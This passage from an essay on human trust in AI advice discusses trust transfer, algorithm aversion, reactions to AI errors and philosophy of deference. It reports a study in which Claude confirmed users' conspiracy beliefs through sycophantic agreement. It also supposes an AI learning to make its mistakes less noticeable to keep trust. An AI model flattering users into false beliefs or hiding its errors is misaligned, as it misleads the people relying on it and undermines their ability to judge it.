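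A Claude model also had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis's test of hard factual questions. Someone who chose a chatbot because of that result would have picked one of the least reliable on voting, though the two tests may have used different versions of Claude. Voting rules differ between states and change between elections, so accurate answers require current local information, which a model can lack even if it reasons well.

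### An experiment with one AI and three tasks

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether trust in an AI carries over between tasks. In the study, 240 American adults used a simulated assistant to find grammar mistakes, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures. The researchers fixed its accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures, and varied the order of the tasks.

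Each task had ten questions. Before seeing the AI's answer, participants decided whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer for them. They then saw the correct answer and estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right next time.

Participants who estimated the AI's accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task estimated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. If one person finishes a task believing the AI is right 85% of the time and another believes 45%, the first would start the next task with an estimate about 12 to 17 points higher, although neither has seen the AI attempt it.

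That difference would have a modest effect on behaviour. Given the link Biswas and colleagues found between beliefs and choices, a belief 12 points higher would raise the chance of handing over a question from 50% to about 55%.

Part of the link between tasks could reflect personality, because people who generally trust machines will report high numbers in every task even if no trust carries over. The AI's actual accuracy provides better evidence, because the researchers, not the participants, controlled which task came first. When Biswas and colleagues left participants' earlier beliefs out of the calculation, the AI's accuracy in one task predicted how much people expected of it in the next.

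Participants also corrected their beliefs slowly. Suppose someone expects the AI to be right 70% of the time and gives that belief the weight of ten earlier answers. After one mistake, the estimate should fall to 7/11, or about 64%. Participants typically adjusted about half as much as they should have, which here would leave the estimate at about 67%. They were this slow even though they saw the correct answer every time. Without feedback, a mistaken belief carried over from another field could last indefinitely.

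In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), people watched a robot succeed or fail at a task. Their trust in the robot then changed more for similar tasks than for different ones, though it still changed somewhat for tasks in another category.

Biswas and colleagues' participants saw the AI's results but had no information about its popularity, so the trust that carried over was based on its record of success. The experiment can't show whether popularity in one field also increases reliance in another. To find out why trust carried over, an experimenter could tell half the participants that a random draw had set the AI's accuracy separately for each task. People who would otherwise infer a general ability should then judge the AI afresh on each task. If trust still carried over, that would suggest the broader and less deliberate tendency that prestige theory describes.

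### How trusting AI with everything can seem to pay

Suppose a user is right 70% of the time in two fields and asks equally many questions in each. An AI is right 95% of the time in the first field and 55% in the second.

| What the user does | Strong field | Weak field | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never defers | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Always defers | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Defers only in the strong field | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |

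A user who always defers to the AI does better overall than one who never does, but makes 15 more mistakes per hundred questions in the field where the AI is weak. A user who looks only at the overall result won't notice these extra mistakes, nor will an employer who measures only the staff's average accuracy.

If a share *w* of the questions comes from the weak field, the user who always defers is right

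95 − 40*w*

percent of the time. This is above 70% as long as *w* is less than 0.625. Deferring on everything can therefore seem to pay even when most of the questions are ones that the user would answer better alone.

Checking answers in the weak field would eventually reveal the problem, but trust from the strong field delays this. Suppose the user has seen the AI get 19 out of 20 answers right in the strong field and counts them fully toward the weak one. After *n* checked answers in the weak field, the user would typically expect the AI's accuracy there to be

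(19 + 0.55*n*) / (20 + *n*)

This estimate falls below the user's own 70% only after 34 answers, and by then always deferring would have caused about five extra mistakes. A user who had seen 190 right answers out of 200 would need 334 answers and make about 50 extra mistakes. Long experience with an AI in a field where it does well can therefore make users slower to learn that it does poorly in another.

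### If AI ability is general

The best argument for carrying trust over from one field to another is that AI may have something like general intelligence, so that success in one field is evidence of ability in others. In Kelly and colleagues' test, GPT-6.2 Astra came first or tied for first in all four broad categories, and the weakest models did badly in all of them. Someone choosing between two models could reasonably prefer the one that did better in another field.

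A system that does well in one field doesn't always do well in another. Gemini 4 Hydrogen was fully consistent on 93% of the groups about mathematics and following rules but on only 48% of those about pictures. GPT-6.1 Terra scored lower on mathematics and following rules, at 87%, but much higher on pictures, at 71%.

If abilities in different fields are partly related, trust should partly carry over. In Brand and colleagues' quiz, scores on different topics had a correlation of about 0.44, so someone one standard deviation above average on one topic would be expected to score about 0.44 standard deviations above average on another. Biswas and colleagues' participants carried over about a third of a standard deviation, which would be about right if an AI's accuracy in one task had a correlation of 0.33 with its accuracy in another.

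The experiment by Biswas and colleagues is good evidence that trust carries over, but weaker evidence for their claim that carrying over any trust is irrational. Participants knew that they were using the same assistant throughout, and nobody had told them that its abilities were unrelated. Carry-over alone also can't show whether trust is based on prestige or performance, because someone who cares only about results may still believe that ability is general.

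An AI's general ability is a better reason to choose it over another AI than to trust its judgment over one's own. A user deciding whether to defer needs to know whether the AI is more accurate than they are on that kind of question. Even the best model may be worse than the user at something the user does well, and people tend to be good at some of the tasks that models do poorly.

The defence gets stronger as AI improves. If the AI in the example were right 75% of the time in its weak field, someone who always deferred to it would be right 85% of the time overall, and deferring would be the best policy in both fields, even though the AI would still be less accurate in one than in the other.

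For voting, it is unclear whether AI has reached that point, because the published error rates don't include how often voters would be wrong without a chatbot. A chatbot that is wrong 14% of the time could help someone who would otherwise guess the deadline, but would harm someone who would otherwise check with the election office.

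## How trust in an AI system collapses, and whether it returns

Anyone who uses a chatbot for long enough will notice a mistake, and the three accounts differ on how trust changes afterward. If people follow an AI for its results, they should lower their trust in proportion to the evidence. Someone who has seen 95 right answers out of 100 and then sees a wrong one should expect an accuracy of 95/101, or about 94%. After 20 wrong answers in a row, the expected accuracy falls to 95/120, or about 79%, and it should rise again as right answers accumulate.

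If people follow an AI because others do, a mistake can drive away users who never saw the mistake. Some people leave, others notice and leave too, and their leaving prompts still more people to leave. If employers or page design keep people using an AI, those people will probably continue after a mistake, even if they say they trust it less.

### How a following could unravel

The prestige model in *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* describes how followers attract more followers, but its formula also works in reverse. A demonstrator's pull depends on its prestige raised to the power of 2.76, the sensitivity that Morgan and colleagues measured in people. If a leader's prestige halves while its rivals' prestige stays the same, the share of its relative pull that remains is

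0.5^2.76 ≈ 0.15

The leader keeps about 15% of its former pull. With a sensitivity of 1, it would keep half.

Prestige in the model also fades with time. At a decay rate of 0.2, it is multiplied by e^(−0.2) at each step, so once copying stops, it halves in ln 2 / 0.2, or about 3.5 steps. These figures are derived from the model, not from observations of leaders losing prestige.

The 15% applies only to a leader whom others have copied many times, because the formula adds 1 to everyone's prestige. A minor figure whose prestige falls from 2 to 1 keeps (2/3)^2.76, or about 33%. The decay rate is an assumption too, and a step has no fixed length in days. In the experiment on people, participants saw running totals of copying, which could never fall. When a company advertises how many people have ever signed up, that total can't fall either, so users would need a figure such as the number of people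 who used the product this week to see an exodus.

The model also implies that a popular system could survive a serious mistake. Suppose two AI systems compete, only the latest round of copying counts, and people choose only by popularity. The leader has 90% of the users until a mistake drives some of them to its rival. If its share drops to 55%, it recovers to 64%, 82% and then 99% over the next three rounds, but if it drops to 45%, it keeps falling to 36%, 18% and then 1%. A cascade starts only if enough users leave at first. Real users also care about accuracy and price, which would make the tipping point less sharp.

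In a story about work that had gone badly, Kornowicz and colleagues found less regret when using AI was the office custom, which hints at this protective effect. But less regret doesn't guarantee that someone would use the AI again.

Trust can also fall suddenly without people copying each other. Participants in the prestige experiment reacted so strongly to differences in accuracy that a group member could lose most of the influence they gained from accuracy after one mistake in ten rounds. They would regain that influence once the mistake was no longer in the last ten rounds. So if users abandon an AI after one error, we can't conclude that they copied each other.

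### Algorithm aversion

Much of the research on machine errors starts from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). Algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than the same advice from a person. Dietvorst and colleagues proposed that people develop it when they see an algorithm make mistakes.

In the first study, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how well applicants would do. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Before the main task, some participants made 15 practice predictions and saw the correct answers. Others saw the model's results for 15 applicants, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten applicants. Each prediction within 5 percentile points of the truth earned $1.

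The model did better than the participants in all five studies. In the studies about business students, people's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's. In the two studies that involved ranking American states by their number of airline passengers, people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't. Of those who saw both the model's and the human results, 83% saw the model do better. Even they tended to choose it less often than people who knew nothing about its performance, though in one of the four studies that allowed this comparison, the difference could have been due to chance.

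Participants also rated their confidence in the model and in the human forecaster, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table compares people who had seen neither perform with people who had seen only the forecaster in question:

| Study | Model, unseen | Model, seen | Human, unseen | Human, seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Students | 3.04 | 2.49 | 2.70 | 2.47 |
| 3a: Airline passengers | 3.40 | 3.34 | 2.85 | 2.90 |
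| 3b: Airline passengers, repeated | 3.75 | 3.34 | 2.92 | 2.78 |
| 4: Students | 3.30 | 2.86 | 3.11 | 2.79 |

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in algorithms faster than in humans, but the last row makes this look less certain. In the first three rows, the human forecaster was the participant, and people may judge themselves leniently. In the last row, from the fourth study, the human was a stranger, and confidence in the stranger fell by 0.32, not much less than the 0.44 drop for the model.

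Some of the loss of confidence in the model was also reasonable. The researchers had described it as sophisticated, but in the first study it would have earned participants an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, so it was close to the truth less than a fifth of the time. Choosing a human who did worse is harder to defend, yet most participants did so even when they were equally confident in the human and the model.

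The studies do not show how people react to a single mistake, because participants saw 10 or 15 predictions at a time and no group saw a model that was always right. Participants also had to choose either the human or the model for all the paid predictions. Nobody saw what other participants had chosen, so a cascade could not have started.

### Which mistakes drive people away

Later studies disagree about whether people are harder on machines than on humans. Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021), in *To err is human, not algorithmic*, call the harsher reaction to erring algorithms "robust". Stachowicz and Idzikowska, in *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, predicted the same reaction but did not find it. They asked 212 people to imagine three decisions that turned out badly, about airline tickets, a winter jacket and a stock market investment. Some read that they had followed wrong advice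 from an AI or a human expert, and the others that they had rejected correct advice. Overall, participants were more willing to consult a human expert again than an AI, but the study did not find this difference among those who had followed wrong advice. The scenarios were imaginary, and the researchers excluded 154 of the 366 people they recruited.

How obvious a mistake is may matter more than who makes it. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, reports four experiments comparing errors that almost anyone can recognise with errors that were just as wrong but harder to spot. The blatant errors put participants off both a prediction program and a language model more than the subtle ones did. Participants avoided another person who made a blatant mistake in much the same way.

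tianpan.co's *Building Trust Recovery Flows* (2026) cites a blatant mistake by Google's AI Overview, which told people to put glue in pizza sauce. People can see that this advice is wrong without knowing much about cooking. But an out-of-date filing deadline looks just like a correct one, and may do far more damage.

If people judge AI as they would a person, an AI's failure at something easy should make them doubt it at everything. An abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) reports that people read too much into an AI's failures on tasks that humans find easy. But Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) found no clear sign of this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors among either the simplest or the most complex. Participants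 then bid for the chance to use the tool, knowing that a correct diagram would earn them 50 cents.

The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Errors on simple diagrams lowered bids by about a cent more than errors on complex ones, a difference that could have been chance. Errors on simple diagrams may not have looked any more foolish than errors on complex ones.

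These bids fell less than the evidence justified. If a 27-cent bid had followed the tool's success rate from 90% to 70% to 50%, it would have dropped to 21 cents and then 15 cents. The bids dropped about half as far, much as Biswas and colleagues' participants made only about half the correction they should have. This was not the sudden collapse that tianpan.co describes, in which trust in AI falls off a cliff after one noticeable error. But the experiment had no group that saw a perfect tool, so it can't show how much the first error reduces trust.

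### Mistakes that nobody notices

If no user can recognise an AI's error, the error gives no one a reason to stop using the AI, so others have no example of stopping to copy. In Jones and colleagues' study, for example, students who had never learned the right answers followed an AI that was always wrong about as often as one that was always right.

Suppose two chatbots each give a wrong answer 10% of the time. Users of the first recognise half of its errors, while users of the second recognise one in twenty. The chance that someone who asks 20 questions notices at least one error is

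1 − (1 − 0.10 × 0.5)^20 ≈ 64%

for the first chatbot and

1 − (1 − 0.10 × 0.05)^20 ≈ 10%

for the second. If everyone who noticed an error left, the first chatbot would lose most of its users and the second only a tenth, although they are equally unreliable. The first could then pass the tipping point in the prestige model while the second stayed well clear of it. A stable following is therefore weak evidence of accuracy in fields where users can't check the answers.

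This is also a problem for the performance account, because people can correct their trust only for the errors they see. An AI that learned to make its mistakes less obvious, without making fewer of them, would keep more trust.

### When one AI's failure counts against others

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested whether people hold one AI system's mistake against another system. Its 13 studies, with 3,724 participants, mainly concerned algorithms that governments use to pay benefits and detect fraud.

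In one study, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly hours of home care the state had cut from 56 to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision and half that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations, on a scale from 1 to 7. Three more studies used other failures:

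| Failure in the story | Participants | Another algorithm will err | Another person will err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security payments | 300 people representative of the US | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Fraud checks | 202 people in technology fields | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits | 502 online workers | 5.44 | 4.77 |

The gap was about half a point or more each time, and people with a technical background showed it too. In the last of these studies, knowledge about AI, measured by a 16-question test, made no difference either.

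Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to a belief that algorithms are much alike. Participants rated the similarity of algorithms at 5.60 out of 7 and that of people at 4.46, and this difference statistically accounted for most of the gap. In a further study, the gap disappeared when the researchers told participants that the systems had little in common.

Everyone in the four studies in the table read about a failure, so some of the gap could reflect participants' existing views of algorithms. In the last study, the researchers tried to rule this out by telling everyone that 35% to 40% of unemployment benefit calculations were wrong. The further study also helps rule it out, because a general dislike of algorithms should have persisted after participants learned that algorithms differ.

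These results suggest that an AI's reputation depends partly on the reputation of AI in general. But the algorithms in the stories had no names, and people may distinguish ChatGPT from Claude more easily than they distinguish "an algorithm" in Arkansas from another in Kentucky.

Only relative standing matters in the prestige model, so a failure would set off a cascade between chatbots only if users blamed one product in particular. If all chatbots lost half their prestige, users would have no new reason to switch between them, but they would have more reason to ask a person or work the answer out themselves.

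Blaming AI systems in general for one system's mistake is sometimes reasonable. Longoni and colleagues point out that different agencies buy or build different systems, so a fault in one state's system is weak evidence of a fault in another's. Commercial chatbots, however, train on overlapping material, so a mistake by one is better evidence that its competitors will make it too.

### Early and late mistakes

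Several experiments have found that the timing of an AI system's mistake affects how much people trust the system at the end of a session, though their results seem to conflict on which mistakes are worse. This suggests that people don't simply count right and wrong answers, since a count of twelve right and one wrong is the same in any order.

In two experiments, Kim, Yang and Zhang (2023, *When Algorithms Err*) found that a large early error reduced reliance on a prediction program substantially and for a long time, while a late one reduced it less and only briefly. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024, *The Trust Recovery Journey*) had 208 people judge 14 legal cases before and after seeing an AI's advice. Participants said they trusted the AI less after both early and late errors, but they followed its advice significantly less only after early ones. Trust and reliance both recovered.

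Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, found that late mistakes reduced trust more than earlier ones. Their 364 participants played either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media, and watched an AI classify 14 images. The AI raised one false alarm, at the beginning, at the end or at a random point, except in the groups that saw no errors. When the false alarm came on the last image, trust averaged 2.72 on a scale from 1 to 5 if the error was serious and 3.35 if it was minor. One participant wrote that the AI "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

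Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured and when. Freel and colleagues asked about trust only once, straight after the last image, so an AI that erred at the end had no chance to regain trust. They also did not measure whether anyone would follow it. Kahr and colleagues found that stated trust also dropped after a late error, but behaviour barely changed. A recent error may therefore reduce people's stated trust in an AI more than their use of it.

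The stakes also seem to matter. In Freel and colleagues' military setting, a serious error at the end lowered trust by about 0.85 points compared with no error. In the social media setting, no such difference was statistically significant.

The lasting effect of an early error is harder to explain as people carefully counting a system's right and wrong answers. People who start with a bad impression may stop paying attention and miss the right answers that would change their minds. Dalhousie University's *Most people don't trust automation* describes an extreme case, in which an automated system improved from 50% to 100% reliability over 300 trials. Participants' trust fell throughout, even after the system had stopped making mistakes.

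### Winning trust back

In Kahr and colleagues' study, a run of good advice restored trust in a system that had made one mistake. The Dalhousie participants also saw a run of good results, but their trust did not recover after starting with a system that was wrong half the time. Recovery may depend on the system having a good record before the mistake.

Designers can also have an AI apologise. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people three kinds of apology from chatbots: a stock phrase, an expression of empathy and an explanation of the error. Participants generally preferred the explanation, but sometimes favoured empathy when the error was a biased answer. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, a study with only 37 participants, people found AI agents more intelligent and likeable if they accepted the blame than if they shifted it to others.

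Users may like a chatbot's apology without following its next piece of advice. On the performance account, an apology should restore trust only if it gives users information about the chatbot's future accuracy. For example, if the chatbot explains that it used last year's deadline, users learn to check its dates. Saying only that it is deeply sorry gives them no such information, so if they trust it more anyway, the evidence doesn't support that increase.

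Having some control over the result seems to help people accept an imperfect algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, report that people will use one if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Kim and colleagues found that the timing of an error stopped mattering when users had more control over how they used the predictions. Neither finding depends on what other people are doing, so the prestige account isn't needed to explain them.

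### Falling trust and rising use

Outside the laboratory, use of AI can rise while stated trust in it falls. According to tianpan.co, 29% of software developers say they trust AI tools, down 11 percentage points from a year earlier, while adoption has risen to 84%. If both figures describe the same developers, at least 55% have adopted AI tools without saying they trust them.

This looks like the third account's prediction of continued use without trust, and some of these developers' employers may insist on AI. But developers can also run the code and see whether it works. A tool that is often wrong can still save time if its mistakes are easy to catch, and a developer who checks everything isn't deferring to it. The figures therefore fit both people who have no choice and people who have learned to use AI carefully, but not a cascade, in which use should fall.

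Researchers also can't use yearly figures to connect a loss of trust to a particular failure, because a year of news and experience lies between the two surveys. To measure the effect of an incident, they need figures from just before and just after it, for the product involved and for its competitors.

They also need to consider what the incident revealed. In 2026, AI models entered real companies' computer systems during tests. That is a good reason to worry about how well developers control their models, but it is little evidence of whether a chatbot can explain a tax form. People who rely on AI for its answers could worry more about the technology and keep using it as before. If a survey's only question were whether they "trust AI", it would correctly record a loss of trust, while usage figures would correctly show no change.

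### What would show a cascade

A cascade should leave a distinctive pattern in daily usage figures. If users react only to a mistake, most departures should come soon after they learn of it. In a cascade, users also react to each other, so departures should keep increasing after everyone has heard the news, and people whose friends or colleagues have left should be the most likely to leave.

That pattern would still be ambiguous, because friends who leave usually explain why. Someone who quits after hearing that a chatbot got a dosage wrong is responding to its performance. Researchers would have to separate the effect of the news from the effect of the departures, and the company behind a chatbot could help. After a public failure, it could tell all its users what went wrong, then show a random half of them how many people were still using the product each day.

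If users who saw the numbers left faster when the numbers were falling than those who did not, users would be reacting to each other. If only a few users left after the failure, seeing that most had stayed should make people less likely to leave. If both halves left at the same rate, that would mean people had left because of the mistake itself. The analysis should treat employees whose company requires the chatbot separately, since they may keep logging in regardless of the numbers.

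The same comparison could continue after the company fixed the fault. People who judge by results should return once they see good answers, whether or not they can see the numbers. People who follow the crowd should hesitate while the numbers are low. At a sensitivity of 2.76, a product with half its old prestige would start with only 15% of its old pull. It could therefore stay unpopular long after it became accurate again if users could see the numbers.

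## When deference to AI is warranted, and how to keep it in line with accuracy

People can abandon an AI that has become accurate, or keep deferring to one whose mistakes they never notice. Calling either an error requires a standard for how much people should defer. The obvious standard is calibrated deference, in which people defer more where the adviser is more accurate than they are and less where it is not. Philosophers disagree about what this standard requires of someone who can't check the adviser's answers.

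### Whether to set aside one's own reasons

An epistemic authority is a source whose word a person treats as a reason to believe something, beyond the arguments it gives. Zagzebski (2014) argues in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* that an authority's belief should replace a person's other reasons on the question, not just add to them, which she calls pre-emption. This applies when someone conscientiously judges that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out themselves. Zagzebski thinks this is compatible with intellectual independence, because people use their own judgement to decide whom to treat as an authority.

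The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Linda Zagzebski's 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* describes a further condition, that if the authority had believed the opposite, the follower would have had a reason to believe the opposite too. Participants in Landes and colleagues' study behaved roughly like this when they moved toward whichever choice AdviceAI recommended, though absurd reasons put them off.

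*Epistemic Authority*, Jäger's (2022) survey of the debate, identifies the authority's better track record as the central argument for pre-emption. Suppose a user would get 70 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right, an AI would get 90 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will typically disagree on 34 questions, with the AI right on 27 (0.9 × 0.3 × 100) and the user right on 7 (0.1 × 0.7 × 100). A user who always defers gets 90 right, while one who overrules the AI in a random half of the disagreements loses 13.5 right answers and gains 3.5, for a total of 80.

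But people can be selective about when they overrule an authority. Jäger retells a story by Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot had carefully planned a long flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński eventually followed. The instructor knew the route by heart, but Bocheński may have had good reasons that the instructor didn't know. If the user in the example recognises two of the seven questions where only the user is right, and overrules the AI only on those, the user gets 92 right.

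This objection is sound, but people need a reliable way to recognise those questions. Feeling certain isn't enough, since Jones and colleagues' participants were often wrong when they felt nearly sure. A better sign is a specific fact that the AI didn't have, such as a medicine the patient forgot to mention. With a chatbot, the patient can usually add the fact and ask again.

A more serious problem with Zagzebski's rule is that followers have to judge for themselves who is more accurate. Jäger describes Jennifer Lackey's objection that people whose thinking has been shaped by terrorists or white supremacists may conscientiously choose a leader from the same group. He replies that such a leader is not a real authority, but accepts that this doesn't help people who can't tell. Lackey's later article, *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, concerns experts who exploit people's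 trust. Followers who set aside their own reasons may also set aside their grounds for suspicion. Participants in experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues made a milder mistake of this kind when they thought an AI was more capable because it took their side.

### How a novice can choose an expert

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) distinguishes real experts from reputational ones. A real expert knows many truths about a field and has more accurate beliefs about it than most people. A reputational expert is someone widely believed to be an expert, rightly or not. Prestige based on supposed knowledge makes someone a reputational expert, so relying on it works only if reputation matches actual knowledge.

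Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can't judge the answers but can learn something about the experts. In one of Goldman's examples, you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing cars. If you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, you have good reason to stop believing the descriptions, even if you know nothing about cars.

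Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, lists five tests that Goldman proposed. Each is difficult to apply to chatbots:

| Goldman's test | Difficulty with chatbots |
|---|---|
| Who argues better | Language models can argue well for wrong answers |
| Whether other experts agree | Chatbots train on overlapping material and may share mistakes |
| What people who assess experts think | Users have to decide which assessors to trust |
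| Whether the expert has interests or biases | Companies gain when their chatbots please users |
| The expert's track record | Users often never learn which answers were right |

Levy objects that novices need expertise to apply these tests well. In a debate about climate change, a well-prepared industry spokesperson may argue better than a climate scientist. Agreement among experts counts for more when they reached their views independently, but scientists rely on one another all the time, and only someone who knows the field can tell whether they do so too much. Levy concludes that people mostly use the tests to extend trust they already have. A patient may come to trust software because a trusted doctor recommends it, whether that doctor is good or a quack.

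Levy's objection is weakest where results are easy to see, since anyone can check whether it rained after a forecast of rain without knowing any meteorology. The objection is strongest in fields where results are hidden, which is also where prestige should matter most according to the theory. Users in those fields need somebody else to check the AI.

### Whether an AI can be an authority

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some AI systems can be epistemic authorities, because an authority must be better placed to know but need not have beliefs. But Lange rejects pre-emption for AI, in which users replace their own reasons with the system's judgment. Users may wrongly assume that a very accurate system has already considered their reasons. A doctor who replaces her reasoning with an AI's unexplained diagnosis also loses any medical basis for believing it.

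Lange proposes that people treat an AI's answer as a strong reason to weigh alongside their own. In practice, they should defer to an AI authority unless one of four things is true:

- The question is outside the field in which the AI has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A human or AI authority of similar reliability disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

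This rule suits a system that reads one kind of medical scan, because hospitals can test the system on that task. The rule is harder to apply to a chatbot that answers questions about everything. Lange accepts that few current systems qualify as authorities. But someone who would otherwise guess can still benefit from an AI that falls short of this standard. Calibrated deference depends on whether the AI is more accurate than whatever the person would do instead.

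The rule is also close to pre-emption, because the user defers whenever none of the four exceptions applies. The main difference is that Lange's user keeps their own reasons in mind and so is more likely to notice when an exception applies. Lange also suggests that AI authorities may have fewer conflicts of interest than human experts because they work without social or economic pressure. This is doubtful for commercial chatbots, whose makers profit from keeping users.

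*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) takes the opposing view that AI systems cannot have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions, and rejects the idea that high accuracy obliges people to rely on them. A defender of Lange could reply that a thermometer has no expertise either, but people have good reason to rely on its readings. The comparison with human experts can still mislead users, who may expect an AI to know its limits as a good doctor does.

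*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on AI and testimony, points out that philosophers usually define testimony as something a speaker intends to communicate. Current AI systems probably lack such intentions. This weakens one argument for pre-emption, which Jäger attributes to Arnon Keren. In Keren's view, people who tell us something invite us to trust them, and accepting the invitation means no longer using our own reasons as a precaution. If an AI cannot invite us to trust it, this argument doesn't apply to it. The argument from track records still applies, because it depends only on accuracy.

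### When people hand over their judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, all from one week in December 2025. One AI model removed conversations where the issue hardly arose, such as purely technical ones. A second, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales. In its summary of the study, Anthropic gives these rates for severe cases:

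| What the classifier looked for | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| The AI could distort the user's beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 |
| The user hands moral judgements to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
| The user treats the AI as an absolute authority | 1 in 3,900 |
| The user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values | 1 in 6,000 |

In some of the severe cases of reality distortion, users described plots against them and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". The users then built more elaborate stories on its replies. Claude mostly distorted beliefs by agreeing with users, and rarely by inventing facts.

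Users who treated Claude as an authority most often cast it as an expert or mentor, with titles such as "Sensei", and less often as their owner or master. The expert or mentor role is closer to prestige than to dominance, though these users deferred much more than an apprentice who admires a hunter. Some asked Claude for permission to make everyday decisions.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of distorted beliefs, judgements or actions, compared with less than 1% of those about software. This fits the idea that people defer most where they can't check the answer. But the study also looked for questions about values, which come up more often in conversations about relationships than about code.

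In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. But it was still above average when users had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them.

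Companies therefore can't rely on users' ratings to detect this kind of harm. Asking users again a week later might reveal messages they regret, but would probably miss false beliefs they still hold. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that developers use in training to score an AI's answers, on 360 prompts designed to tempt an AI into taking over the user's judgement. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't much change how often the AI's replies did this.

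### What the classifiers can and cannot show

The classifier can identify patterns and compare topics, but the rates it produces are rough estimates. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but this standard counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement.

Rare events are also hard to count because even a very low error rate can produce many false alarms. The classifier flagged severe reality distortion in 0.076% of conversations. If it wrongly flagged just one harmless conversation in 5,000, or 0.02%, about a quarter of the flagged cases would be false alarms. Sharma and colleagues found one clear kind of false alarm in the authority cases, where some users had made Claude call *them* "Master".

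The classifier also rated the potential for harm in single conversations. It couldn't measure what happened to users afterwards or what they would have believed without Claude. Signs that a user had actually adopted distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. The true rates could be higher, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

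These figures don't measure how often people defer too much. Sharma and colleagues treat deference separately, since a child can sensibly defer to a parent. Someone who accepts a wrong filing deadline and thanks the chatbot may look like a satisfied user with an ordinary question. The study is therefore good evidence that extreme cases exist and are rare on Claude, but it reveals little about everyday over-reliance. Rates on other chatbots could be quite different.

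The share of rated conversations with at least moderate risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether users came to depend more on Claude or different people began to leave ratings.

### Mistakes that everyone makes together

Even if each person defers sensibly, a group can end up worse off. Suppose 101 advisers independently answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time. The chance that the majority is right is

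Σ C(101, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(101 − k), for k from 51 to 101

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k advisers are right. This comes to about 99.999%, so the majority would be wrong only about once in 75,000 questions.

Now suppose all 101 defer to one AI that is right 90% of the time. Each adviser's accuracy rises by 20 percentage points, so each has followed Zagzebski's rule correctly. But they are all wrong whenever the AI is wrong, so the majority is wrong 10% of the time.

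Shared mistakes matter more for some purposes than for others. If 101 people each use the AI to answer a question about their own taxes, the average number of mistakes falls from about 30 to about 10, which is an improvement even though the mistakes happen together. But if a patient asks a second doctor to check a diagnosis and both doctors defer to the same AI, the second opinion adds almost no information.

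A group can tolerate some deference. If 20 of the 101 advisers follow the AI and the others judge independently, the majority will still be right about 93% of the time when the AI is wrong. If 40 follow it, that falls to less than 2%.

The example overstates the independence of human advisers, who also read the same books and listen to one another. But chatbots could worsen the problem because one system can advise millions of people.

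Copying whoever gets the best results does not necessarily prevent shared mistakes. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) ran 2,301 simulations in which scientists collected data, built theories and copied parts of one another's theories. The simulated scientists could see only how well a theory fitted the data they had collected, while Louis and Dubova could also see how well it described the simulated world.

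When the scientists in the model copied apparently successful theories more strongly, they discarded bad theories efficiently but explored fewer alternatives. The gap between their theories' apparent and actual quality also grew. The model has no AI advisers and leaves out reputation, so it can't show how people respond to chatbots. But it suggests that success bias alone, without prestige, could lead a group to settle on a shared mistake.

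### Showing people how accurate an AI is

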